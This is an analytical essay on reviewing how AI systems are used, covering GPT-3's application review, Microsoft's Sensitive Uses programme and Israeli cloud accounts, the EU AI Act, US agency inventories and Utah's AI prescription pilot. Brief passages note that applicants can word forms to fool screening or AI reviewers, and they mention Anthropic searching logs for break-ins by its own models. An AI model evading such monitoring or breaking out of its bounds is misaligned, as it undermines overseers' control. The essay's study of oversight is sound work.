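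Auditors could save a great deal of work by following warning signs instead of sampling at random. If those signs led them to 1% of declarations that contained a quarter of the undeclared dangerous deployments, they would get the same 32% with about 63 people. Some audits should still be random, because otherwise nobody would learn which warning signs the auditors were missing.

### Approving a whole class at once

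A regulator could approve leaflet translation once, on conditions, and let every pharmacy that meets them go ahead. NIH's draft biosafety policy is a small step in this direction because it lets one committee member approve certain lower-risk work. Suppose 950,000 of the million deployments fall into 200 classes, and each class gets a 400-hour review. The classes would need 50 reviewers and the remaining 50,000 deployments about 313, so the total would drop from 6,250 reviewers to about 363.

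Reviewing deployments by class adds two kinds of error. First, a single decision covers deployments that may differ in risk. A triage tool may be acceptable where a nurse checks the low-urgency patients and dangerous where nobody does. Second, each mistake affects more deployments. One bad decision lets through every deployment in a class, 4,750 on average, whereas a careless review of one hospital's deployment does harm only at that hospital.

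Somebody also has to decide which class a deployment belongs to, and if the deployer decides, review again relies on self-identification. The best protection is to define a class by what the software permits. A tool that can only translate leaflets would then belong to its class however the pharmacy describes it, while a general assistant might not belong even if the pharmacy describes it as "for translation".

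Spot checks within a class can find common faults but not rare ones. If inspectors examine 300 randomly chosen deployments and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% are faulty. To rule out a danger that affects one deployment in 10,000 with the same confidence, they would need to examine about 30,000. Class approval therefore works for problems that are frequent enough to measure, such as mistranslated leaflets and missed triage cases, but it is a poor way to find somebody building a weapon.

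### Letting software read first

Automated screening would send only suspicious cases to human reviewers. If the software flagged 90% of the dangerous deployments and 5% of the harmless ones, about 50,000 cases would need review, which 313 reviewers could handle. With the same 80% detection rate, they would catch 72 dangerous deployments instead of 80. Missing eight more seems a good trade for a 95% cut in staff, and false alarms would also fall from 9,999 to about 500.

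Those results depend on applicants being honest. A dishonest applicant can reword an application until it passes, and if every provider buys the same screening product, the same wording will pass at all of them. Software is harder to fool when it examines how a deployer uses the model instead of just reading the application.

The records needed for review often exist already. Microsoft's compliance software had "audited" more than 50 billion interactions with its Copilot assistant by July, though Office 365 IT Pros points out that "audited" here only means recorded. AlphaSense gives a separate figure of 7.6 billion agent activities. Reviewing each of those activities for one minute would take about 79,000 people a year, so software has to do the first pass.

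Anthropic searched for break-ins by its own models in stages, with a first scan that left about 2% of the transcripts for closer reading. An earlier search had missed one incident because it didn't cover the relevant records. Even a screening system that makes few errors on the logs it reads can miss incidents in deployments whose logs it never receives.

### AI reviewers

The next step would be to let a model judge the case. Some encouraging evidence comes from the DNA supplier study, which put the cost of checking a customer at $1.18 with AI assistance and $14.04 with a human reviewer, with no loss of accuracy. But confirming that a customer belongs to a real laboratory is a narrower job than deciding whether the laboratory's plans are safe. METR's investigators used AI agents for a more open-ended task at OpenAI, and the agents were often unreliable.

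AI reviewers would probably make the same mistakes. If two independent reviewers each miss 20% of dangerous cases, both miss only 4%, but if they are copies of one model and miss the same cases, both miss 20% and the second review catches nothing more. A model that reviews deployments of itself may also share the blind spot that makes them dangerous. Applicants could write their forms to influence the reviewing model. The triage models fixed on the patient's first complaint, and a reviewer that did the same with an applicant's stated purpose would be easy to mislead.

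People could supervise the AI reviewer, but a person who sees 125 false alarms for every real danger may start to approve cases without reading them, even if each approval requires a human signature.

A regulator could at least measure how well an AI reviewer works by copying NIST's blind test of DNA screening tools, using invented applications. Mixing a few hundred dangerous ones in with the real applications would give a decent estimate of the detection rate s, which the biology committees never had for their own work. Repeating the test after every update to the reviewing model would cost very little. Invented applications only cover dangers that somebody has thought of, so experts in virology or computer security would have to keep writing new ones. That would probably be a better use of their time than reading routine applications.

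## What happened when AI companies reviewed their customers' uses?

OpenAI once tried to review every public application of its best model. In June 2020 it opened GPT-3, a model that continues whatever text it receives, to outside developers through an API, which let their software send text to the model and get a reply. Developers needed OpenAI's approval before showing the results to more than five people. Microsoft has reviewed only the projects it considers most sensitive, and Anthropic tried to rule out particular uses in its dealings with the US military.

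### GPT-3, one application at a time

OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers partly so that it could withdraw access from anyone who misused it. OpenAI said in 2020 that its reviewers considered how risky and open-ended an application was, who would use it, and what the developer would do about misuse. An application that turns any prompt into large amounts of text is easy to use for spam, so developers could improve their chances of approval by limiting the topics, capping the length of the output, or having a person check the output.

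OpenAI required little paperwork from developers. On a form it has since retired, they summarised their product in a few lines, gave sample prompts and length limits, and described their customers and safeguards. They also sent a video of up to two minutes for each feature, which had to include at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. OpenAI usually replied within two business days with an approval, a request for more information or a refusal. The video was a good idea because reviewers could watch the product handle a bad request before anyone used it, although the developer chose that request.

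OpenAI's guidelines divided uses into those it almost always approved, those it decided case by case and those it did not allow. Packt's *Exploring GPT-3*, a guide for developers, puts a program that answers questions from a prepared file in the first group, though approval was still not guaranteed. In February 2021 OpenAI clarified that it would not allow programs that generate tweets and Instagram posts. A reply in *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?* quotes another rule, which prohibited applications that mislead users into thinking a person is answering.

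Chatbots had to serve a clear business purpose or have some other value to the user. In a forum discussion, *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a developer complained that a change in the rules had made their product unacceptable halfway through development. Another objection in the discussion was that OpenAI banned certain topics in every setting, even though a character in a game can hardly mislead anyone about the real world. That criticism is fair, because banning a whole topic gives up the main advantage of reviewing uses.

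Some applications reached the public before OpenAI knew about them. Jason Rohrer, a game designer, used a borrowed test account to launch Project December, a website where people could build their own chatbots. One man built one that closely imitated his dead fiancée. According to NDTV, OpenAI told Rohrer to water the project down or close it, and asked him to add an automated monitoring tool. He refused to add the tool and lost access. It isn't obvious that the chatbot harmed the man, who had built it and knew what it was. OpenAI was worried about what others might do with the site, and couldn't find out without the monitoring.

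Even an honest developer may not know what users are doing. Someone used Philosopher AI, an application that wrote answers of up to six paragraphs, to post on Reddit for a week. Gizmodo reports that an outsider noticed unusual activity and other users recognised the six-paragraph answers. The developer discovered only then that the application's bot detection was not working.

Nine months after the launch, more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, which was producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps*. That is about eight new applications a week, not counting refusals, which a small team could review. But if all the words came from those applications, each averaged 15 million words a day, and reviewers who had seen a two-minute video knew very little about that output.

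### Why OpenAI stopped

By early 2022 OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that many were not doing what the company had feared. It had designed its guidelines and detection around dangers such as political disinformation and malicious software, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had capped the length of answers because earlier influence campaigns had relied on long articles written by people, but a pilot study then found that the caps had little effect on how often users broke the rules. The lists of biological agents had a similar weakness, since their drafters could include only dangers they had thought of.

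OpenAI removed the approval requirement in stages, as an announcement by OpenAI (2021) and the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) record.

| Date | What developers had to do |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Apply for access, then get approval for each application before launch |
| November 2021 | Sign up without a waiting list, but still submit applications for review |
| October 2022 | Submit the application, but launch without waiting for approval |
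| November 2022 | Nothing in advance; OpenAI monitors for violations |
| November 2026 | Get approval for national security, police and intelligence uses, and for services that give others direct access to the models |

The change may not have been so clear-cut. The news report *The company also launched a more powerful API* (March 2023) describes a mostly automated replacement for pre-launch review as still to come.

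OpenAI expected monitoring to prevent misuse more effectively and to cause developers less trouble at the start, according to its notice, quoted in *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*. Both expectations were reasonable. Monitors can examine what people ask the model to do, while reviewers had only the developer's plan. But OpenAI had set up the API partly to earn money, and every developer who gave up during the review was a lost customer. It did not publish the figures needed to test its claim, such as how many applications it had refused and how many approved ones had later broken the rules.

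Monitoring has failed too. OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters* describes AkiraBot, a program that used an OpenAI model to write a different advertisement for each website it targeted. The activity went unnoticed for four months, until the security company SentinelOne told OpenAI, which then closed the account. Pre-launch review might not have done better. The spammers could have described their program as a marketing assistant, or gone ahead without approval, as Rohrer did.

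The rules that took effect on 20 November 2026 bring back review for a small group of customers. OpenAI may grant exceptions for otherwise prohibited uses after considering the customer, the proposed use, the safeguards and the customer's commitments to follow the rules. Each approval covers only that customer and use, under the stated conditions. This is almost purely use-specific review. It is much more manageable than the 2020 version because there are far fewer police forces and intelligence agencies than software developers.

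### Microsoft's Sensitive Uses programme

Microsoft has reviewed selected AI projects since 2019. Its staff must report a project if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, such as their access to healthcare;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury;
- restrict or undermine people's human rights.

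These triggers are about as vague as the biological ones, but they cover misuse explicitly, and meeting any one of them is enough to trigger a review. A hospital triage tool would meet the first and probably the second.

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI runs the reviews. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes a team of engineers, lawyers, social scientists and others that can call on a panel of specialists from elsewhere in the company. Above them is a council led by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, with senior managers from every part of the business, including sales. All these people work for the company that wants to sell the product, so the arrangement is closer to a university committee than to the HHS review above the funding agency.

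Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, over 450 of them in the year to June 2026. That leaves an average of about 240 a year before then, so annual submissions have roughly doubled. Nearly 30% of the latest year's submissions, or about 135, were products Microsoft built for particular customers, and about 28 of those were in healthcare and the life sciences.

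Microsoft's registry contains tens of millions of agents, so 135 cases can't be a review of what customers do in general. The programme covers systems that Microsoft develops or deploys. If the hospital asked Microsoft to build its triage tool, the project should go to the Sensitive Uses team, but if the hospital built the same tool on Microsoft's cloud, it would normally have to do its own review.

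The programme has imposed specific conditions on the cases it does cover. Smart Impression drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report, and reviewers worried that it might describe findings that weren't there. Microsoft therefore left the feature off by default and designed the software so that a draft could enter a patient's record only after a radiologist had approved it. More than 100 radiologists first tried it on 40,000 reports. By the end of a later public trial, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three-quarters with minor edits or none. These rates show that the tool was useful, but they are weak evidence of safety, because a tired radiologist may also accept a draft that is wrong.

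In another case, the team behind Copilot Voice, a spoken version of Microsoft's assistant, had to prevent it from imitating real people. The team added a check that blocks any output that differs too much from the voices the product offers. A reviewer of the underlying model might have asked for the same check, but would have had no list of permitted voices to compare the output with.

Refusals are harder to study. Microsoft has said that it declined to build and deploy some applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*, but its headline figures count submissions rather than refusals, so they don't show what share of projects the Sensitive Uses team rejects. A low number of refusals would be hard to interpret, as with the journal editors who screened biology papers.

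### Limited Access

Microsoft also has a stricter system, called Limited Access, which covers a few services and does apply to customers' own uses. Customers need approval to use Microsoft's facial recognition or its custom neural voice, which produces artificial speech. They also need approval to take full control of the content filters on OpenAI's models in Microsoft's cloud. Depending on the service, Microsoft may require them to register each use, get it approved in advance, and later confirm that the information they gave is still accurate. Government agencies must meet strict criteria before using facial recognition, and nobody may use the voice service to impersonate a politician in a misleading way.

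Facial recognition suits this treatment because it does one thing, and a customer can reasonably be expected to explain whose faces they want to recognise and why. A general-purpose model has too many uses for there to be a similarly obvious question to ask. The rule on content filters suggests a way round the problem. Any customer can use the model with its normal safeguards, and only those who want to weaken them have to explain their use, much as in trusted-access programmes for biology and cybersecurity, so the virology laboratory might have to apply but the pharmacy chain never would.

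### The Israeli military's cloud accounts

On 15 May 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its cloud or AI services to harm people in Gaza, or had broken its terms of service. Employees and members of the public had raised concerns after press reports. Microsoft had interviewed dozens of employees, studied documents and hired an outside firm. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli defence ministry did with other cloud companies.

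Less than three months later, on 6 August, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms prohibit that use. The company hired a law firm, Covington & Burling, to investigate again. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some of the ministry's accounts. *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) describes evidence about the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (AP News, 2025) makes a stronger claim than Smith did, reporting that the review had determined that the products were helping to carry out mass surveillance.

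Caution was appropriate because the investigators had not looked at the stored files. Microsoft promises not to read its customers' content in this kind of investigation, so the investigators worked from financial records, internal documents and messages. Such records can show how much storage a customer bought and where it was, but not whether it held phone calls or payroll data. Smith thanked The Guardian, which had learned more about the use than Microsoft because its sources had information that the company could not reach.

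Besides privacy, another obstacle was getting information from staff. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the business and human rights institute IHRB, argues that the first review cleared Microsoft partly because the best-informed people were the least forthcoming. What appears to be a copy of a later Guardian article, published by Palestina Komitee, adds that several employees who managed projects with the unit had served in it or were still reservists. Microsoft has said that senior executives, including its chief executive, did not know about the stored calls. A company needs its local staff to report sensitive uses, but these employees had ties to the customer and a contract to protect.

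The Sensitive Uses programme was not well placed to catch the problem either, because it covers AI projects and storing recordings is an ordinary cloud service. Recordings become much more useful for surveillance once software can transcribe, translate and search them, but a reviewer who looked only at the AI service might have seen a harmless request for translation.

Microsoft closed the investigation in June 2026 and announced several changes. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) reports that the company will strengthen its checks before signing national security contracts and look more closely at how it handles employees' security clearances in some countries. It will also check whether customers are still following its rules when political circumstances or sensitive projects change. This last check is the most useful, because a contract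 that was acceptable in peacetime may not be in a war. But The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* points out that the contents of the military data remain unexamined. An outside inspector with a security clearance could examine them if the contract allowed it, but few armies would agree to that.

Microsoft acted 50 days after the article appeared. Disabling the accounts was presumably quick, so Microsoft spent almost all of that time investigating and deciding what to do. The decision had a limited effect because Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel, and the unit could turn to other cloud companies that already had contracts with the ministry.

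### Who may rule out a military use?

In announcing the decision, Smith wrote that Microsoft is not a government and, like any company, decides what to offer its customers. The US Defense Department rejected that position when Anthropic took it. Anthropic supplied the department with its Claude models but barred their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. At the end of February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic challenged the designation in court in March.

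The department argued that Congress and the courts set limits on the armed forces, and that a supplier should not be able to add its own. It also said it did not intend to use the models in either of the ways Anthropic feared. Anthropic replied that today's models are not reliable enough to control weapons on their own, and that surveillance law was written before AI could assemble scattered, legally obtained data into a detailed picture of someone's life.

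I think the department is right that elected governments should ultimately make these decisions. A private company's view of acceptable warfare has no democratic authority, and the next company's view may be worse. But a supplier usually knows more than its customer about how its product fails, and businesses routinely refuse to sell things for purposes they consider unsafe. The demand for "any lawful use" would also have removed use-specific review from the contract, leaving only the law, which may be years out of date on surveillance. The threat to treat a supplier as a security risk is hard to justify as a way to settle a disagreement over terms, since the government could have bought from someone else.

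OpenAI's November 2026 policy sets limits on similar subjects. It supports approved national security work but requires human judgement over the use of force and refers to prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance. Such limits depend on someone being able to tell when a customer breaks them. A company that could not see what one foreign unit kept in its cloud would have at least as much trouble monitoring use on a classified American network.

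### Which of biology's failures came back?

All the companies' reviews again relied on self-identification. OpenAI relied on developers to submit their applications and describe them truthfully, and Microsoft relies on its staff to report sensitive projects. Microsoft now has employees answer a few factual questions to determine which requirements apply to a generative AI product. That should reduce honest mistakes, since "does it control a computer?" is easier to answer than "is it high-risk?", but it won't stop someone who wants to avoid the review.

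AI companies have a worse conflict of interest than universities reviewing biology research. A university that stops the ferret experiment loses a grant, but the grant does not automatically go to another university. An AI company that refuses a customer may lose the revenue to a competitor without preventing the use. HHS did not have this problem with P3CO review, because it had no competitor to which a rejected scientist could take the same proposal.

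Reviewing customers' uses raises a privacy problem that life-science committees largely don't face. A biosafety inspector can open a virologist's freezer, and the virologist has no general right to object. But companies promise business customers that nobody will look through their data, and without that promise a hospital could not put patients' records in the cloud. Automated monitoring partly solves this problem for AI services, because software can flag suspicious requests without a person reading the rest. But it would not have revealed what was in the Israeli unit's stored files unless Microsoft had been willing to scan them.

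Some other problems with life-science review did not recur at AI companies. Federal policy can't reach privately funded laboratories, but a company's rules apply to all its customers, whoever pays for the work, except those who run a model themselves. Reviews also did not take months. OpenAI's target was two days, compared with the 90 days planned for reviews of risky biology, although its reviewers had much less to consider, with only a five-line summary and a short video.

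Secrecy was also a problem in the AI companies' reviews, and outsiders have less power to overcome it. GAO could examine HHS's procedures, interview its officials and publish recommendations that the department had to answer. No public auditor has done the same for the applications that OpenAI refused in 2021 or the projects that Microsoft declined to build.

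## What happened when governments reviewed uses of AI?

Governments should find it easier than companies to review uses of AI, since they don't lose a sale when they refuse a use and their auditors can make officials explain themselves. But a government that uses AI also wants to finish its own projects. The European Union has written rules for whole categories of use, US federal agencies have reviewed their own uses, and Utah has approved individual products that prescribe medicine. So far only the federal agencies have produced enough results to judge.

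### Europe's rules for intended purposes

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and built it around each system's "intended purpose", meaning the use the supplier describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The proposal banned a few purposes, such as social scoring by public authorities. It imposed duties on systems with a longer list of high-risk purposes and imposed none on most other AI.

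Reviewing AI by its intended use suits a triage tool, which a company designs and sells for triage, but not a model like GPT-3, which had no particular purpose and which selected developers had already been using for ten months. A company selling such a model could have avoided the high-risk duties by not recommending it for any use on the list. The duties would have fallen on whichever business built a triage tool with it, although that business couldn't inspect the training data or change the weights.

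Lawmakers tried several solutions. In late 2021, national governments discussed a draft that largely excluded general-purpose systems until someone gave them a high-risk purpose. A year later, they wanted to apply an adapted version of the high-risk duties to any general-purpose system that might have a high-risk use, which would have covered nearly all of them. ChatGPT had made the problem obvious by June 2023, when the European Parliament voted for its preferred approach of separate duties for the developers of the underlying models.

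The Act that became law in 2024 does roughly what Parliament wanted. Developers of general-purpose models must document their models and provide information to the businesses that build on them. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act identifies partly by training compute, must also test for serious risks and reduce them.

A use can now be high-risk in two ways. The AI may be a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs outside assessment under European safety law, as many medical devices do. Or its purpose may fall within listed uses in eight areas:

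- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services
- law enforcement
- migration
- justice and democratic processes

A supplier can still decide that a listed system is not high-risk, for example because it only prepares material for a person's decision. This exception never applies to systems that profile people. The supplier records its reasons and, in every area except biometrics, also checks its own compliance with the high-risk duties. This again relies on self-identification, although national authorities can overrule a wrong classification and fine the supplier.

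Legal responsibility can pass from the supplier to the buyer when an AI system's purpose changes. If the hospital buys a general assistant to draft letters and then uses it to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first, it has given the assistant a high-risk purpose and takes over the supplier's duties, including risk management and technical documentation. The original supplier must help by providing information unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

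If a few nurses start pasting patients' notes into the assistant on busy nights, the hospital could acquire a manufacturer's duties before any manager knows about it. It seems fair to put the duty on whoever chose the new purpose, but here the hospital may never have formally chosen one.

The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. The technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late, and several countries had not yet named authorities to enforce the rules. The 2026 amendment moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

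More than five years after the proposal, nobody can say whether the high-risk rules prevent harm or what they cost. The delay suggests that use-based rules are slow to prepare. Lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models late, yet those rules took effect in August 2025, well before the high-risk duties. One likely reason is that a few developers can agree on a code of practice faster than people across eight areas of public life can agree on standards.

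### How American agencies rate their own AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management, issued a memorandum in March 2024 requiring agencies to identify AI uses that affected people's rights or safety. According to Just Security, agencies had to stop any use they couldn't bring up to minimum standards. In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced the memorandum with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which kept most of the safeguards and merged the rights and safety categories into one, "high-impact".

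Under the memorandum, a use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect on rights or safety". The memorandum lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume are high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision or action.

Suppose a federal agency ran all three of the earlier examples. The triage tool would be on the list, which includes patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment. The medicine leaflets probably wouldn't be, because translation counts only if the result is legally binding or directly informs an agency's decision. Federal virologists could plan experiments with a model without any review under these rules, even though their use most resembles dual-use research of the three. The list includes the design and use of hazardous biological agents, but the memorandum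 does not govern AI that agencies use to carry out basic or applied research.

An agency that has a high-impact use must follow seven practices:

1. Test the system before deployment, under conditions that reflect real use.
2. Complete a written impact assessment.
3. Monitor the system for harm and for changes in how it works.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
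6. Give people affected by a decision a timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal.
7. Let users and the public comment, where appropriate.

Testers who can't see inside a supplier's model can send it questions and study the answers. The impact assessment must cover the purpose, the quality of the data, the costs and the possible effects on privacy and civil rights. A reviewer who did not help develop the system then looks for gaps, and a named official signs to accept the remaining risk. The reviewer works for the same agency, much as a university's dual-use committee works for the university.

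Agencies can avoid some or all of these practices in three ways. An official can write to the agency's chief AI officer explaining why a use on the list is not high-impact. The agency can run the use as a pilot if it is limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies it, and staff apply the practices where practicable. Or the chief AI officer can waive a practice on the grounds that following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations.

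A waiver takes the most work. Only the chief AI officer can grant one, after a risk assessment of the particular system. The officer must report it to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid. Agencies must publish a summary of each waiver and of each decision that a listed use is not high-impact.

### What the inventories show

US federal agencies publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets them report 20 routine uses, such as drafting documents and summarising reports, collectively, and tells them to include other uses when in doubt. They may not leave something out merely to avoid embarrassment. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to take part.

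Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in 2025, up 69% in a year. Some of that growth came from better reporting. NASA's total rose from 18 to 425 after it began listing research and development uses it had previously left out, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

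Agencies rated 445 AI uses, or 12.3%, as high-impact. In 2024, they had placed 351 uses, or 16.5%, in the older rights and safety categories. The rates vary widely between agencies.

| Agency | Uses in the 2025 inventory | Rated high-impact |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | Nearly 450 | 2 uses, under 1% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 use, under 1% |
| Homeland Security | About 240 | 23% |
| Justice | About 315 | 36% |
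| Veterans Affairs | About 365 | 215 uses, 59% |

Agencies do different work, so their shares of high-impact uses should differ. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, and NASA says most of its AI is still in research. It is harder to explain why a health department has almost no AI uses that significantly affect health or rights. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* found that HHS had listed 13 more uses that were presumed to be high-impact but then determined not to be.

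One of the 13 extracts information from reports about the safety of children released from the department's care. In a very similar 2024 entry, the AI recommended which reports staff should read first, and HHS rated that use as affecting safety. The new entry doesn't mention this feature. If the department removed the feature, the lower rating may be right, but if it only removed the description, staff could still be told to read a child's urgent report last, without the safeguards.

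HHS also plans to have AI read scholarship essays and "do the first cut at scoring". It did not list this use as even presumed high-impact, although applicants might reasonably think it should have.

Agencies across the government decided that 110 listed uses were not high-impact. Brookings also matched more than 1,000 entries between the two years and found that 32 had lost their higher rating and eight had gained one. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

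The phrase "principal basis" has become as troublesome as "reasonably anticipated" was in biology. The 2024 memorandum also used it, but its lists of presumed cases covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision, but much easier to establish whether it plays any part.

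The narrower test saves work. A tool that helps staff search old records doesn't need an appeals process, and if every tool that informed a decision counted, the agencies might have to write thousands of impact assessments. But under the narrower test, the rating depends on how closely staff check the AI's answers, which an inventory doesn't show.

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets policy for the federal workforce, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026), the office reasoned that if an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work, the official's review is the basis for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, generally welcomed the clearer instructions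 but objected that a tool which summarises and recommends candidates will obviously influence who gets the job.

Anex-Ries is right about the influence, but the exemption also relies on officials having time for an independent review. Two months later, an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An agency in that position might claim the exemption even though its staff no longer carry out the review.

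### The deadline of April 2026

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the seven practices in place or stop using the AI. Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some of the required information about safeguards. An agency may test a tool and fail to record it, so the public can't tell from the inventories whether the safeguards themselves were missing.

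For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Veterans Affairs had filled in the safeguard information for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. These reviews produced results, and no committee in the biology record dealt with so many cases at once.

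At other agencies, the paperwork changed more than the practice. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its own inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The Energy Department changed the rating of two deployed uses, both Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory, so the requirements no longer applied to them. An office assistant may well not be high-impact, but the timing is suspicious. The Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Homeland Security departments had published no update.

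Almost no agency used a waiver. The Energy Department had one, which excused a document-search tool from independent review even though the department rated the tool as not high-impact. By contrast, 110 listed uses were ruled out of the high-impact category. This is probably because an agency using a waiver has to admit that the use is risky and justify the waiver again each year, while a lower rating avoids both. Counting waivers is therefore a poor way to measure how often agencies skip the safeguards.

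Homeland Security published its revised inventory in late July, nearly four months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compares it with the January version:

- Customs and Border Protection lowered the rating of a mobile identity tool for travellers, gave no reason, and deleted the safeguard information it had previously provided.
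- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate reader from deployed back to pilot, which can exempt it from the safeguards. The tool had been in operation since September 2025.
- ICE disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been running since June 2025. The January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.
- The Transportation Security Administration raised the rating of a screening tool to high-impact and described its safeguards.

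The last change shows that officials sometimes correct a rating upward. ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", used since 2019 to rate from one to five how likely a person was to abscond while immigration officials processed their case. The department did not say whether it retired the tool because of the review or because the tool didn't work.

### What the auditors found

Outside auditors have repeatedly found the inventories unreliable. In an early audit, GAO recommended that 15 agencies correct or complete theirs. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that Homeland Security did not check whether staff had characterised each use correctly.

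The Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to small firms and guarantees their loans, published its first inventory of AI uses in March 2026. Officials couldn't tell GAO why earlier inventories had never appeared, and blamed missing documentation and staff turnover.

In September the agency's inspector general reported that the new inventory omitted a pilot that looks for fraud in pandemic loans. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) quotes the inspector general's view that the pilot was high-impact. Managers disagreed, even though the model might flag someone's loan as fraudulent. The inspector general has the better argument, because OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes detecting fraud in government services. As a pilot, it might still have been exempt from most of the safeguards, but the chief AI officer would have had to certify it.

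The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations. This review had a clear advantage over the companies' reviews, because an official with legal powers found a missing use, challenged its rating and published the disagreement. But an inspector general can't inspect every use. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* criticizes the typical entry for being only a sentence long, so a citizen who reads one usually can't tell whether the rating is right.

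### Utah's AI prescriptions

Utah reviews far fewer uses of AI but examines each much more closely. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax a state rule for one AI product, but only if the agency that regulates the industry agrees, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which AI writes initial prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight.

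| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews every decision afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a sample each week |

The stages keep the number of unchecked mistakes low while the state knows least about the system. Suppose the AI prescribes wrongly for one patient in 50. The physician would expect to see two mistakes among the first 100 patients, with an 87% chance of seeing at least one. The physician could stop each mistake before it did harm. In the second stage, about eight of the 400 patients would receive a wrong prescription, but the physician could still correct it.

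The stages also produce evidence about how often the AI makes mistakes. If the physician finds none in the first 100 cases, the state can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3%. After 500 cases without a mistake, that upper limit falls to about 0.6%. These figures hold only if the physician recognises every mistake and later patients resemble the early ones. They would be more convincing if the physician chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.

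Rare mistakes could easily go undetected. If the AI makes a serious error once in 1,000 patients, there is a 61% chance that none will appear among the first 500. Such an error might turn up later in the weekly samples, depending on their size. In an earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, reviewers sample about 10% of them, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. At that rate, reviewers would see, on average, one in ten wrong prescriptions.

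That is tolerable mainly because Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A wrong cream may irritate a patient's face or leave the acne as it was, and some creams are unsuitable in pregnancy. Isotretinoin, an oral drug for severe acne, can cause serious birth defects, so a system that could prescribe it would need a much lower error rate. Software can also enforce the list, whatever the patient types and however badly the model reasons. But the list can't prevent a wrong diagnosis, and a patient whose rash is not acne may lose time on a cream that doesn't help.

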